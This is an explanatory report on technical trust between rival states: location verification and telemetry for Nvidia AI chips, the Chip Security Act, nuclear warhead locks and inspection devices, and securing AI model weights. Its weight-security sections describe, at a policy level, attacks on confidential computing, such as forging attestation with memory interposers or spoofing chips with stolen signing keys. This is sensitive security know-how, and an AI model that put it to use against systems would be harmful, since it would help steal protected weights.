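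It is less clear how the software establishes location. In its May announcement, Nvidia described grouping servers by the site where the operator had enrolled them and did not mention network delays. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relying on The Register, says the signed data include these delays, which auditors can use to check that a chip is at its licensed site. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how audits will verify location. If the software relies only on the site name an operator enters, a smuggler can enter the name of a permitted site.

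### What exposed telemetry revealed in China

Monitoring data can reveal a chip's probable location even if nobody designed it to. In October 2026 the Israeli security company Lava reported 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The United States strictly limits exports of the B300 to China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the technology news site The Information traced the addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava's post did not name.

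Lava found the chips through DCGM Exporter, an ordinary Nvidia monitoring tool that operators had left open to the internet. Anyone who connected could see each chip's exact model and unique identifier without a password. Lava counted 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses in China, including 374 from the Blackwell generation. Worldwide, it found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, and almost 60 percent of the GPUs were idle at the time.

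The chips may not have been in China. Lava warned that an operator can route traffic through a Chinese address while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its finding did not prove an export violation. A signed reply to a nearby Chinese server within a millisecond or two would have been much stronger evidence that the chips were in China. Nvidia could also compare the identifiers with its sales records to learn who bought the chips.

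Nvidia did not deny the finding, but called smuggling a "nonfactor". It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed smugglers had diverted less than half a percent of controlled products. But court cases include only smugglers whom investigators caught. Even half a percent of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers.

Fleet Intelligence uses some of the same monitoring technology but sends its data to Nvidia instead of leaving it open to strangers. A foreign government that obtained such data could learn a good deal from it. If, for example, 2,000 chips went from idle to nearly full power on the same morning and stayed there for 60 days, that would look like a company training a large AI model. At 4 × 10^14 calculations a second per chip, the run would take about 4 × 10^24 calculations, which gives a rough idea of the model's size. The telemetry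 would not include the model itself or its training data.

Monitoring software can also have flaws. Lava had earlier found one in DCGM Exporter that let anyone who could reach the tool crash it, and Nvidia fixed the flaw.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could withdraw its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

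The bill offers three main ways to check where chips are: site inspections, company declarations, and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill might not lead to automatic tracking. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" visits, which need not be unannounced, so an owner could hide evidence before inspectors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia did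 not respond to a request to confirm this.

Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, but other evidence supports him. An Nvidia official had described a working method eleven months earlier. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a former Intel engineer judged that location verification would take only a firmware update and not much work. The article also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because a method that works for cooperative customers may fail against a smuggler willing to take a chip apart.

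Nvidia had also warned in August 2025 that building in backdoors or kill switches would be "a gift to hackers", according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). This is a strong argument against a remote shutdown function. It is a weaker one against a signed reply, which gives a hacker no control over the chip, though records of thousands of chips' locations would still be worth stealing.

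Supporters answer that the act rules out such functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the act as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A company could still choose to add either one.

By early December the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed gave his consent. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed very little, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century, and the final text was not yet public. In November the Trump administration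 had been discussing the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

### Was China right in 2025?

China's internet regulator was largely right that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips was mature. Less than five months after the summons, Nvidia had demonstrated a method that worked through a software update, and by the end of 2026 it was requiring that method for American audits.

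Fleet Intelligence does not support the accusation that the H20 contained a backdoor. The software is separate from the chip, customers install it themselves, and Nvidia has published the agent's code. The service also offers no attestation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. The claim that the chip can be shut down remotely remains unproven, and Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence cannot shut chips down.

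Nvidia's assurances in December 2025 depended partly on customers being free to decline the software. A company that needs Nvidia's chips to stay in business now has little real choice. Its own customers have even less, because a Chinese company that rents computing power from firms in Malaysia might never learn that telemetry about its work goes to Nvidia. Because the software is disclosed, these companies can still ask their supplier about it, measure what it sends, or move sensitive work to other chips, options that a backdoor would not give them.

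Beijing does not appear to have responded publicly to the requirement of 30 November, but it had already condemned the wider policy. In July, after reports that the Chip Security Act and two related bills would go into the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesperson called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). Both statements were about trade and sovereignty, not backdoors. China may have little to gain from complaining about the requirement itself, since it mainly affects companies in other countries and any restricted chips in China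 should not officially be there.

Chinese officials have better grounds to worry about the measures that may follow. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, once chips had the necessary controls. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. An advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, much as CNAS had proposed, and the licence would be checked before the GPU could connect. If the American government could withhold the licence, it would have the kill switch that China's regulator warned about.

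## Nuclear security help that was refused and inspection equipment both sides could trust

After 2001 Pakistan accepted American training and equipment for guarding its nuclear weapons, but the United States did not hand over the electronic locks it puts on its own warheads. American officials thought sharing the locks would break the law, and Pakistani officials feared the locks would contain a hidden kill switch, even though Pakistan was a partner of the United States rather than a rival. Inspectors checking a warhead face a harder problem, because both sides have to trust the same radiation detector. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the trust needed, but no treaty has used them.

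### What Pakistan accepted

The New York Times revealed the American programme on 18 November 2007. The Bush administration had spent $100 million on it over six years and had asked the newspaper to hold the story for three, according to NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment among the supplies. The United States was also paying for a training centre that was behind schedule. An earlier New Yorker article had described offers of high-grade fencing and Kevlar blankets.

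Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Times report distorted. It described the help as "rudimentary training and ideas" and said the detectors were basic equipment for catching smugglers at ports, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). The ministry added that Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear. Pakistani Air Commodore Banuri said in 2008 that one red line was American access to nuclear weapons sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*.

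Pakistan had reason to keep Americans away from these sites. In late 2001 its leaders did not know whether the United States would attack their nuclear weapons if they refused to help against the Taliban. President Pervez Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret new locations. In 2005 a senator asked Condoleezza Rice, soon to be secretary of state, what would happen to the weapons if Islamists seized power. She answered that the United States was "prepared to try to deal with it". An American engineer installing a fence at a storage site would learn where the site was and how its guards worked, which soldiers would need to know to capture it.

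Pakistan could use goggles and helicopters without letting any Americans in, but the United States could not see what its money achieved. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the US Energy Department, said in 2009 that there was little transparency about the spending, though he thought it "money well spent". That year Admiral Michael Mullen, America's top military officer, told senators that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal.

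### Why the United States kept its warhead locks

A permissive action link is an electronic lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents the weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rebellious officer cannot easily use it. Designers bury the lock deep in the weapon so that nobody can simply wire around it, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

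The Bush administration debated whether sharing these locks would be legal and whether it would be dangerous, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but the treaty counts it as a non-nuclear state because it had not tested one before 1967. In practice, American officials could often share equipment with other uses, such as fences and radiation detectors, but not devices that only work in a nuclear weapon. The locks belong to the second group, even though they make a weapon safer. They are also secret, because anyone who studied one might learn how to get past the locks on American weapons.

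The Times reported that Pakistani officials suspected that American technology inside their warheads might include a secret kill switch. The fear was reasonable. The United States first fitted such locks in the 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe, so that allied troops could not fire them without American permission. Pakistan would have chosen its own codes, but an American lock could have had a second, hidden code that disabled the weapon. As with the H20, tests could not rule this out, and Pakistan might have discovered it only during a war with India. American engineers would probably also have needed to know how Pakistan's warheads worked to fit the locks.

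It remains unclear how much the Americans taught Pakistan about building its own locks. In February 2004 NBC reported that the United States was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". The report's producer, Robert Windrem, later said American and Pakistani sources had told him of discussions about how the locks work. The Times wrote that the United States had shared "ideas — but not technologies", without naming the recipient countries. Former Pakistani military officials say Pakistan developed its locks without American help.

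These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because American experts may have explained the principles and left Pakistani engineers to design and build the locks. The difference between sharing ideas and sharing technology matters a great deal for trust, although Windrem thought it hardly mattered because a country that can build a bomb can build a lock for it. Pakistani engineers could check an American idea and build the lock from parts they had chosen. Bad advice could still do damage, as it did to Crypto AG's customers, but a kill switch is much harder to hide in an explanation than in a finished device.

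Sharing ideas might still have been illegal. George Bunn, who helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, told Columbia Journalism Review that the treaty was unclear about such talks, but he was "reasonably confident" that other American laws and international agreements would prohibit them.

### China's request at the test site

China had asked for the same locks, known as permissive action links, two decades earlier. The best account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen and was the first Westerner to see it. The Chinese scientists there asked him for help with the locks. Agnew passed the request on in Washington, but the Energy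 Department refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty was a weaker reason to refuse help to China than to Pakistan. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so it counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which bans only helping non-nuclear-weapon states to acquire weapons. American secrecy rules were probably the greater obstacle. Agnew called the refusal short-sighted, and he had a point, since an unauthorised Chinese launch would have endangered Americans too.

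There is less evidence of Chinese interest in the locks in the 1990s. When Hecker visited China's weapons laboratories in October 1994, his hosts wanted to work together on warhead safety and security, but he does not mention a second request for the locks. Earlier that year, he and his colleagues had written to the Energy Department that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. They also thought that Chinese warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design, and that an accidental explosion at one point in the conventional charge might set off a nuclear explosion.

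These exchanges also gave both countries chances to spy. Agnew took rock samples from the tunnels at Lop Nur to Los Alamos. Scientists there wanted to know how the ground at Lop Nur carried the shock of an explosion, which helps in estimating the size of a nuclear test from far away. Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and three of them worked in or with American intelligence. When Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused.

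Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage, according to Hecker, and the State Department initially limited the cooperation to nonproliferation and keeping nuclear material safe. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting and accounting for such material at a civilian institute in Beijing. The cooperation collapsed the following year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

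### A detector that neither side fully trusts

Pakistan and China could keep foreign equipment out of their warheads because they had not agreed to let anyone inspect those warheads. A treaty that required states to destroy warheads would need inspections. The country that owns the weapons, called the host, would bring out a sealed container and say it held a warhead. The inspectors would need to know that the container did not hold an empty shell or a dummy, with the real warhead hidden elsewhere.

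Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a radiation detector can identify it through the container. But a detailed measurement also contains clues about how much plutonium there is, what surrounds it and how the parts fit together. The host country cannot show these details to foreigners. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a legal reason to withhold them, because a non-nuclear state could use them to learn how to build a bomb.

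An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The host must be sure that the device doesn't store the measurement or transmit it to the inspectors, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't altered it to show yes every time. If either side supplies the device alone, the other has good reason to reject it. The inspectors also can't take the device home afterwards to examine it, because it may contain secret information.

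### The British and Norwegian prototype

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how to check that warheads are being dismantled. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project also tested whether a non-nuclear state could take part in inspections without learning secrets. The two countries swapped roles in a 2009 exercise in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so they could practise without a real weapon or any secret material.

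The two countries designed the information barrier together. A germanium detector measured the gamma rays, and a simple electronic unit checked for preset energies, then lit a green or red lamp. In the exercise, these energies were the two strong gamma-ray energies of cobalt-60. A later version was meant to recognise plutonium suitable for weapons, which contains little of the isotope plutonium-240. The lamp could, for example, turn green only if there were at least ten atoms of plutonium-239 for every atom of plutonium-240. Inspectors would see the lamp but not the exact ratio.

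Joint design lets both sides know what each part is for and keep it simple enough to examine, but it does not prove that a particular unit follows the design. The British and Norwegian teams addressed this with random selection. The host provides several identical units, and the inspectors choose one to use and others to take apart. The host has to prepare all of them before it knows which ones will be used and which will be taken apart.

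Suppose there are ten units, and the inspectors use one and dismantle another. The host has the best chance of cheating successfully if it alters five. The probability that the inspectors use an altered unit and dismantle an honest one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent, but they also have a 50 percent chance of dismantling an altered unit and catching the host. If they dismantle five units instead of one, the host does best by altering only one, and its chance of success falls to 10 percent.

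These figures assume that the inspectors will recognise an altered unit when they take it apart. Random selection does not help if every unit contains the same backdoor and nobody can find it. A backdoor is easy to hide among the millions or billions of transistors in a modern processor, so the method works best for simple electronics.

The lamp also gives inspectors little information, because a lump of weapons plutonium in a box would turn it green whether or not it was part of a warhead. Inspectors could add tests for the mass and shape of the plutonium, but each test gives the host another measurement to protect and another part of the device to check.

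### Comparing two warheads

In a 2014 Nature paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here, the claim is that the item being inspected is the same as a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

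The method sends a beam of neutrons through each item onto a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of liquid droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble. The detectors have no electronics for anyone to tamper with, and the inspectors only have to count the bubbles.

Before the inspection, the host secretly puts bubbles into the detectors. It chooses the number in each one so that a genuine warhead will bring the total to the same agreed figure everywhere. Suppose this figure is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one particular detector. The inspection would then go like this:

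1. The host prepares two sets of detectors, with about 700 bubbles in that position in each set.
2. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other item.
3. The neutron beam adds about 300 bubbles if the item is genuine.
4. The inspectors count about 1,000 bubbles in every detector, whatever the shape of the warhead.

If the second item is a fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles, the count is 1,150. A count of 1,000 usually varies by about 32 at random, so a difference of 150 would be hard to explain by chance.

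The host could try to hide this by starting with 550 bubbles instead of 700. The fake would then give the right total, but if the inspectors put that set behind the genuine warhead, they would count only 850. A host that prepares one set for each item has to guess which set the inspectors will put behind which item. It has a 50 percent chance of guessing right once, but only about a 3 percent chance of guessing right in all five rounds with new detectors.

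If the host always started with exactly 700 bubbles, only the 300 added by the beam would vary, and the total would typically differ from 1,000 by about 17. Inspectors who repeated the measurement could work out the secret number 300 from the size of that variation. The host therefore also varies the starting number at random, by just enough to make the total vary as an ordinary count of 1,000 would. If the items match, the result then contains no information about the warhead's design.

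The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported an experiment in Nature Communications. They used neutrons to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell whether two arrangements matched without revealing the pattern. The cubes were much simpler than a warhead and contained no nuclear material, so the experiment confirmed the principle but did not show that the method would work in a real inspection.

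The inspectors still need a genuine reference warhead. If the host supplies a fake one, every identical fake will match it. They could reduce this risk by picking a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to keep dummies on the missiles it relies on. The two items must also be placed very precisely, because a small shift would look like a difference between them and could reveal details of the warhead's edges. High-energy neutrons also pass through different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way, so a host might replace weapons plutonium with a less suitable kind without being detected unless inspectors added another test, such as one using lower-energy neutrons.

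### A detector with a processor from 1975

Moritz Kütt and Glaser took a different approach to suspect electronics in a 2019 paper in PLOS ONE, building an information barrier around the 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and later ran the Apple II home computer. Its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads decades later, so they had no reason to add a backdoor for that purpose.

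The 6502 is also simple enough to check. It has roughly 3,500 transistors, compared with tens of billions in an AI chip such as the H20, and hobbyists have photographed the 6502 and worked out its whole circuit. Because manufacturers sold it in large numbers, inspectors and hosts can each buy old examples from sellers who don't know how the chips will be used. An intelligence service would find it hard to tamper with all of them.

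Kütt and Glaser's prototype records the gamma rays from a reference item, compares them with those from the item under inspection, and shows only whether the two match. Unlike the bubble detectors, it has to store the secret measurement of the reference item, so the host would have to keep control of the device after the inspection. The 6502 is slow and can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory, but that is enough for such a coarse measurement. The researchers tested the prototype with ordinary radioactive sources, not warheads.

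The age of the design only helps if the chip itself is old. A manufacturer still makes modern versions of the 6502, and a forger could put a new chip with extra circuits into an old package. Inspectors would need to take some of the chips apart, which is practical with 3,500 transistors and a large supply of spares. They would also have to trust the other parts of the device, including the program, the memory and the circuit that turns the detector's signal into numbers. A backdoor in any of these could falsify the result even if the processor had none.

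### What treaties have used

No arms-control treaty has used an information barrier, the bubble-detector comparison or an old processor to confirm that a warhead is real. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency came closest in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. They developed information barriers for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons, but never put them into regular use. The more recent tests involved allies or a single research team, so they provide little evidence of how well a device would work if the host were determined to cheat.

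Inspectors have used simpler radiation detectors under treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar SS-25, and American inspectors measured neutrons outside closed missile canisters to tell the two apart. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors could use neutron detectors to check a host's claim that an object was non-nuclear. If the claim was true, the test could not reveal warhead secrets, so the equipment did not need an information barrier.

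New START limited deployed warheads, but it did not require either country to destroy any, and it did not let inspectors confirm that a particular warhead was genuine. It expired in February 2026.

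## Protecting AI model weights when neither side trusts the other's technology

American and Chinese AI companies both want to prevent theft of their model weights, and much of the advice on how to do so is public. A company can build many of the protections itself or buy them from domestic suppliers. The AI chip is much harder to replace, and it has to process the weights in readable form, so its designer could build in a backdoor to reach them. Hardware that both countries could trust is still mostly at the proposal stage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, but neither appears to have announced anything about protecting weights.

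### What guarding the weights involves

Much of the work on this subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 through RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They concluded, SecurityWeek reported, that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the strongest attackers. The necessary measures, which might take five years to put in place, included completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts weights only inside itself.

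In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned the highest of the five levels into a draft list of requirements. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 leading experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A laboratory would keep the weights in one building, on machines with no internet connection, and run only approved code there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave these machines. Anything too large to send at that speed would have to travel on encrypted disks.

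The speed limit works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. Suppose a laboratory limits outgoing data to one million bits per second. That is enough for about 40 pages of text a second, but a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so copying it would take 93 days even if the thief used the whole link and nobody noticed. A thief who accepted a slightly worse copy could shrink each weight to half a byte and finish in about 46 days, so the laboratory would need some margin. A company with millions of customers could not work within such a limit, so the standard is meant mainly for laboratories that use their best models internally to automate their own research.

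### What the recipient has to accept

Some of these protections require only an idea from abroad, while others require foreign equipment that stays in contact with its maker:

| What the recipient accepts | Example | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | The idea of limiting how fast data can leave | Give bad advice |
| Code it can inspect | A program that checks a machine before sending it the key to the weights | Hide a backdoor that looks like a mistake |
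| A finished device | A box that encrypts traffic between two data centres | Build in a weak cipher or a kill switch |
| A live service | Intrusion monitoring with rules and updates from the maker | Collect secrets, or change the product after an inspection |

An AI chip is a finished device, but it needs drivers and firmware from its maker, so it has some of the risks of a live service.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to accept from a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for its electronic warhead locks with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and Soviet engineers could then build their own.

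Even a published standard can contain a hidden weakness. The international standards body ISO and the American standards agency NIST both approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between two constants in the standard could predict the generator's output. Independent cryptographers pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST didn't withdraw the generator until 2014, after the Snowden disclosures. A country that built the generator itself could have avoided the danger by choosing its own constants.

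### A Chinese laboratory on American chips

Suppose that a Chinese laboratory, whatever the export rules, has servers with Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips in its own building. It wants to hide its weights from its technicians and from any hackers who get into the servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how these machines protect data in use. Together with a key server that the laboratory runs itself, the protection could work like this:

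1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and stores the key on the key server, which is a separate machine.
2. The Intel processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted area of memory that the rest of the server cannot read or alter. The Nvidia chip starts in its own confidential mode, and the two chips encrypt everything they send each other.
3. Each chip signs an attestation statement, which includes measurements of its software or firmware.
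4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If everything matches, it sends the key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them over the encrypted link to the Nvidia chip, which turns them back into readable form to calculate an answer.

A technician with full rights on the server would see only encrypted data. If a hacker altered the software in the virtual machine, the measurements would change and the key server would not send the key.

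The laboratory's check of the Nvidia chip ultimately relies on trusting Nvidia. The company fuses a secret key into each chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a chain of five certificates from a chip's attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. Each certificate authenticates the next one down, and Nvidia signs the root itself. The laboratory can check every signature, but it cannot check whether Nvidia has kept its signing keys safe or whether someone at the factory copied the chip's secret key. Intel is the root of trust for the other half of the system, so the laboratory depends on two American companies.

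An American agency that had Nvidia's signing keys could write a program that imitates an Nvidia chip and give it a valid certificate. If the agency also broke into one of the laboratory's servers, it could connect this program in place of the real chip. The virtual machine would accept the certificate and send the weights to the program.

The laboratory could block this attack by recording the identity of each chip on delivery and refusing all others. This would not help if the agency had a copy of the secret key from one of those chips. It also would not help if Nvidia released firmware with a hidden flaw, because attestation shows only that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia released.

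Any chip that computes with the weights has access to them, so confidential computing does not make the laboratory more dependent on Nvidia than it already was. It does protect the weights against the laboratory's own staff and ordinary hackers. To keep them from the American government, however, the laboratory has to rely on protections outside the chip, such as an isolated network and a Chinese-made device that limits outgoing data. A chip with a backdoor would then have no easy way to send the weights out, though it could still stop working on a preset date.

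Researchers are also trying to identify chips without the maker's key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that recognises a graphics chip by its memory timing and rejects claimed locations that do not fit the network evidence. The test needs no special hardware or Nvidia certificate. It could help a laboratory detect a swapped chip, but it cannot protect the data inside a chip.

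### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In 2025 several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could get round this kind of protection. A server's main processor keeps most of its data on separate memory modules and encrypts what it sends to them. The researchers put a small circuit board between the two, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and read or altered the encrypted traffic. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer could spot repetitions. One team used these repetitions to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation statements, which could let an ordinary computer pass as a protected one.

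Nvidia's data-centre chips are harder to tap because their memory is in the same package as the processor. But in the example the weights reach the Nvidia chip through a virtual machine on the Intel processor, so a forged Intel statement could cause the key server to send the key to an unprotected machine.

Chipmakers usually do not promise to stop such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of the gaps between current chips and their own standard, and they want protection against tampering wherever a chip handles readable data. Chipmakers cannot add that protection to installed chips with an update.

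A laboratory that keeps its servers in a guarded building mainly has to worry about a bribed technician, while one that rents servers abroad has to trust everyone who can open them. The attacks are most damaging to the hope that attestation could reassure a rival government, because the party under suspicion owns the machines and can work on them unsupervised for months.

### An American laboratory on Chinese chips

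An American laboratory that ran its model on Huawei's Ascend chips would have the same problem. Its key server could confirm that a genuine Huawei chip was running genuine Huawei firmware, but only if the laboratory trusted Huawei's root certificate. Chinese intelligence officers could demand Huawei's help under China's 2017 intelligence law. The laboratory could reduce the danger by running the chips on an isolated network and limiting outgoing data with American-made technology.

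The problem is less urgent for American laboratories because they can buy leading chips at home, but they can still learn from research on Chinese chips. In current Blackwell servers, the main processor must help isolate the AI chip's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to do this on their own. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, promising because users don't have to trust the main processor. An American chipmaker could adopt the idea without buying anything from Huawei.

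### Building separately to a shared standard

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on technical standards for protecting weights while each keeps its own security measures secret. This would follow the example of international cooperation on encryption, where countries have shared standards but built their own secure systems. The standards could cover cryptographic methods, or how a protected chip should communicate with the rest of a server.

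Sharing a published security standard instead of equipment removes the fear of a foreign backdoor in the equipment, because each country makes its own or chooses a supplier it trusts. The standard could still contain bad advice, although experts in both countries can study it for years before anyone relies on it. Governments can also use a standard to help their own companies, since a rule that only one country's chips could meet would exclude the other country's chipmakers without mentioning nationality. Neither side would know whether the other had followed the standard.

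The idea is easy to begin putting into practice because much of the material already exists. However, the SL5 standard is only at version 0.1, and American laboratories and security specialists did much of the work on it. Its acknowledgements include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. A Chinese laboratory might distrust the document for that reason, but it could still judge each requirement on its merits.

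Chinese companies also differ in how much they want to keep secret. Some publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a standard for hiding weights would be useless for those models.

### Open designs and the factory problem

An open design lets a recipient check a device for hidden functions before accepting it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research agency ARIA, applies this idea to AI chips. It proposes putting a small "guarantee processor" next to each chip, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. A laboratory could then prove, for example, that it had kept a training run below an agreed size, without showing anyone the model.

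The plans would be open because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues, there may be nobody whom all parties to an international agreement would trust to look closely at their AI programmes. The system is mainly meant to check how laboratories use their chips, but an open processor of this kind could also control the release of the keys to model weights. The rules for releasing the keys would then not be a foreign company's secret.

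The recipient of a program can compile its published code and compare the result with the program it received, as the British inspectors tried to do with Huawei's software. Chips can't be checked as easily. Someone at the factory could add a circuit missing from the plans, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a change could bypass every other protection. A country could make the guarantee processor in its own factory, but then its rival would have to trust that factory.

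The AI chip next to the guarantee processor handles the readable weights, and its design would probably remain a company secret. Open designs are therefore more useful for key servers and other small devices than for the main chip. Reproducible software is already in use, while the guarantee processor is still a proposal. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss what states would need besides the technology before they could trust it.

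### Equipment from two suppliers

The SL5 standard requires a laboratory to use two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on every connection between its sites. The second device encrypts what the first has already encrypted, so an eavesdropper who can break only one of them learns nothing useful. The standard takes this "Rule of Two" from the NSA.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that either supplier has built in a backdoor to read the traffic. If the two suppliers act independently, the chance that both have done so is 1 percent. A laboratory that distrusts both countries would be better protected by one American and one Chinese device than by two American ones, because the NSA and Chinese intelligence are unlikely to share their backdoors. The protection is weaker if both devices contain the same flawed encryption library.

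The second device also makes sabotage easier, because either one can cut the connection. If each has a 10 percent chance of containing a kill switch, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. A laboratory would accept this risk if it feared theft more than interruption, and it could keep spare devices from a third supplier.

Companies already sell such devices, so this is the most mature of the technical proposals. But Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even several good encryption devices can protect a long-distance connection against the strongest states. The method also cannot protect weights from the AI chip that does the calculation, because adding a second chip would not hide them from the first. Cryptographers can calculate on encrypted data, but their methods are still far too slow for the largest models.

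### Joint devices and one-way reports

Engineers could also build a tamper-resistant module that stores the weights, does the calculations and releases only the answers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts consulted ranked such a module eighth in importance among AI security projects and confidential computing fourth. The experts were judging how to protect AI companies, not how rival states might work together. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

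If American and Chinese engineers designed the module together, neither side would have to accept a design the other had prepared in secret. They could also take apart randomly chosen units, as in the British and Norwegian project, so that anyone who later altered a few units would risk being caught. But a module fast enough for a leading model would contain billions of transistors, so a clever engineer might still hide a backdoor in the shared design. Each side would also know the weak points of the device that guarded the other's most valuable models.

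Bucknall and colleagues see a similar danger in jointly developed tools for checking an agreement, because a partner could add a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. A joint device is therefore more realistic for a narrow task, such as measuring how much data leaves a building. Nobody appears to have built one for this purpose with a rival state.

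A laboratory could also report on its security through a data diode, a fibre-optic link with only a transmitter at the laboratory's end and only a receiver at the other. Nobody could send an update or a shutdown command back through it. Some power stations and military networks already use data diodes.

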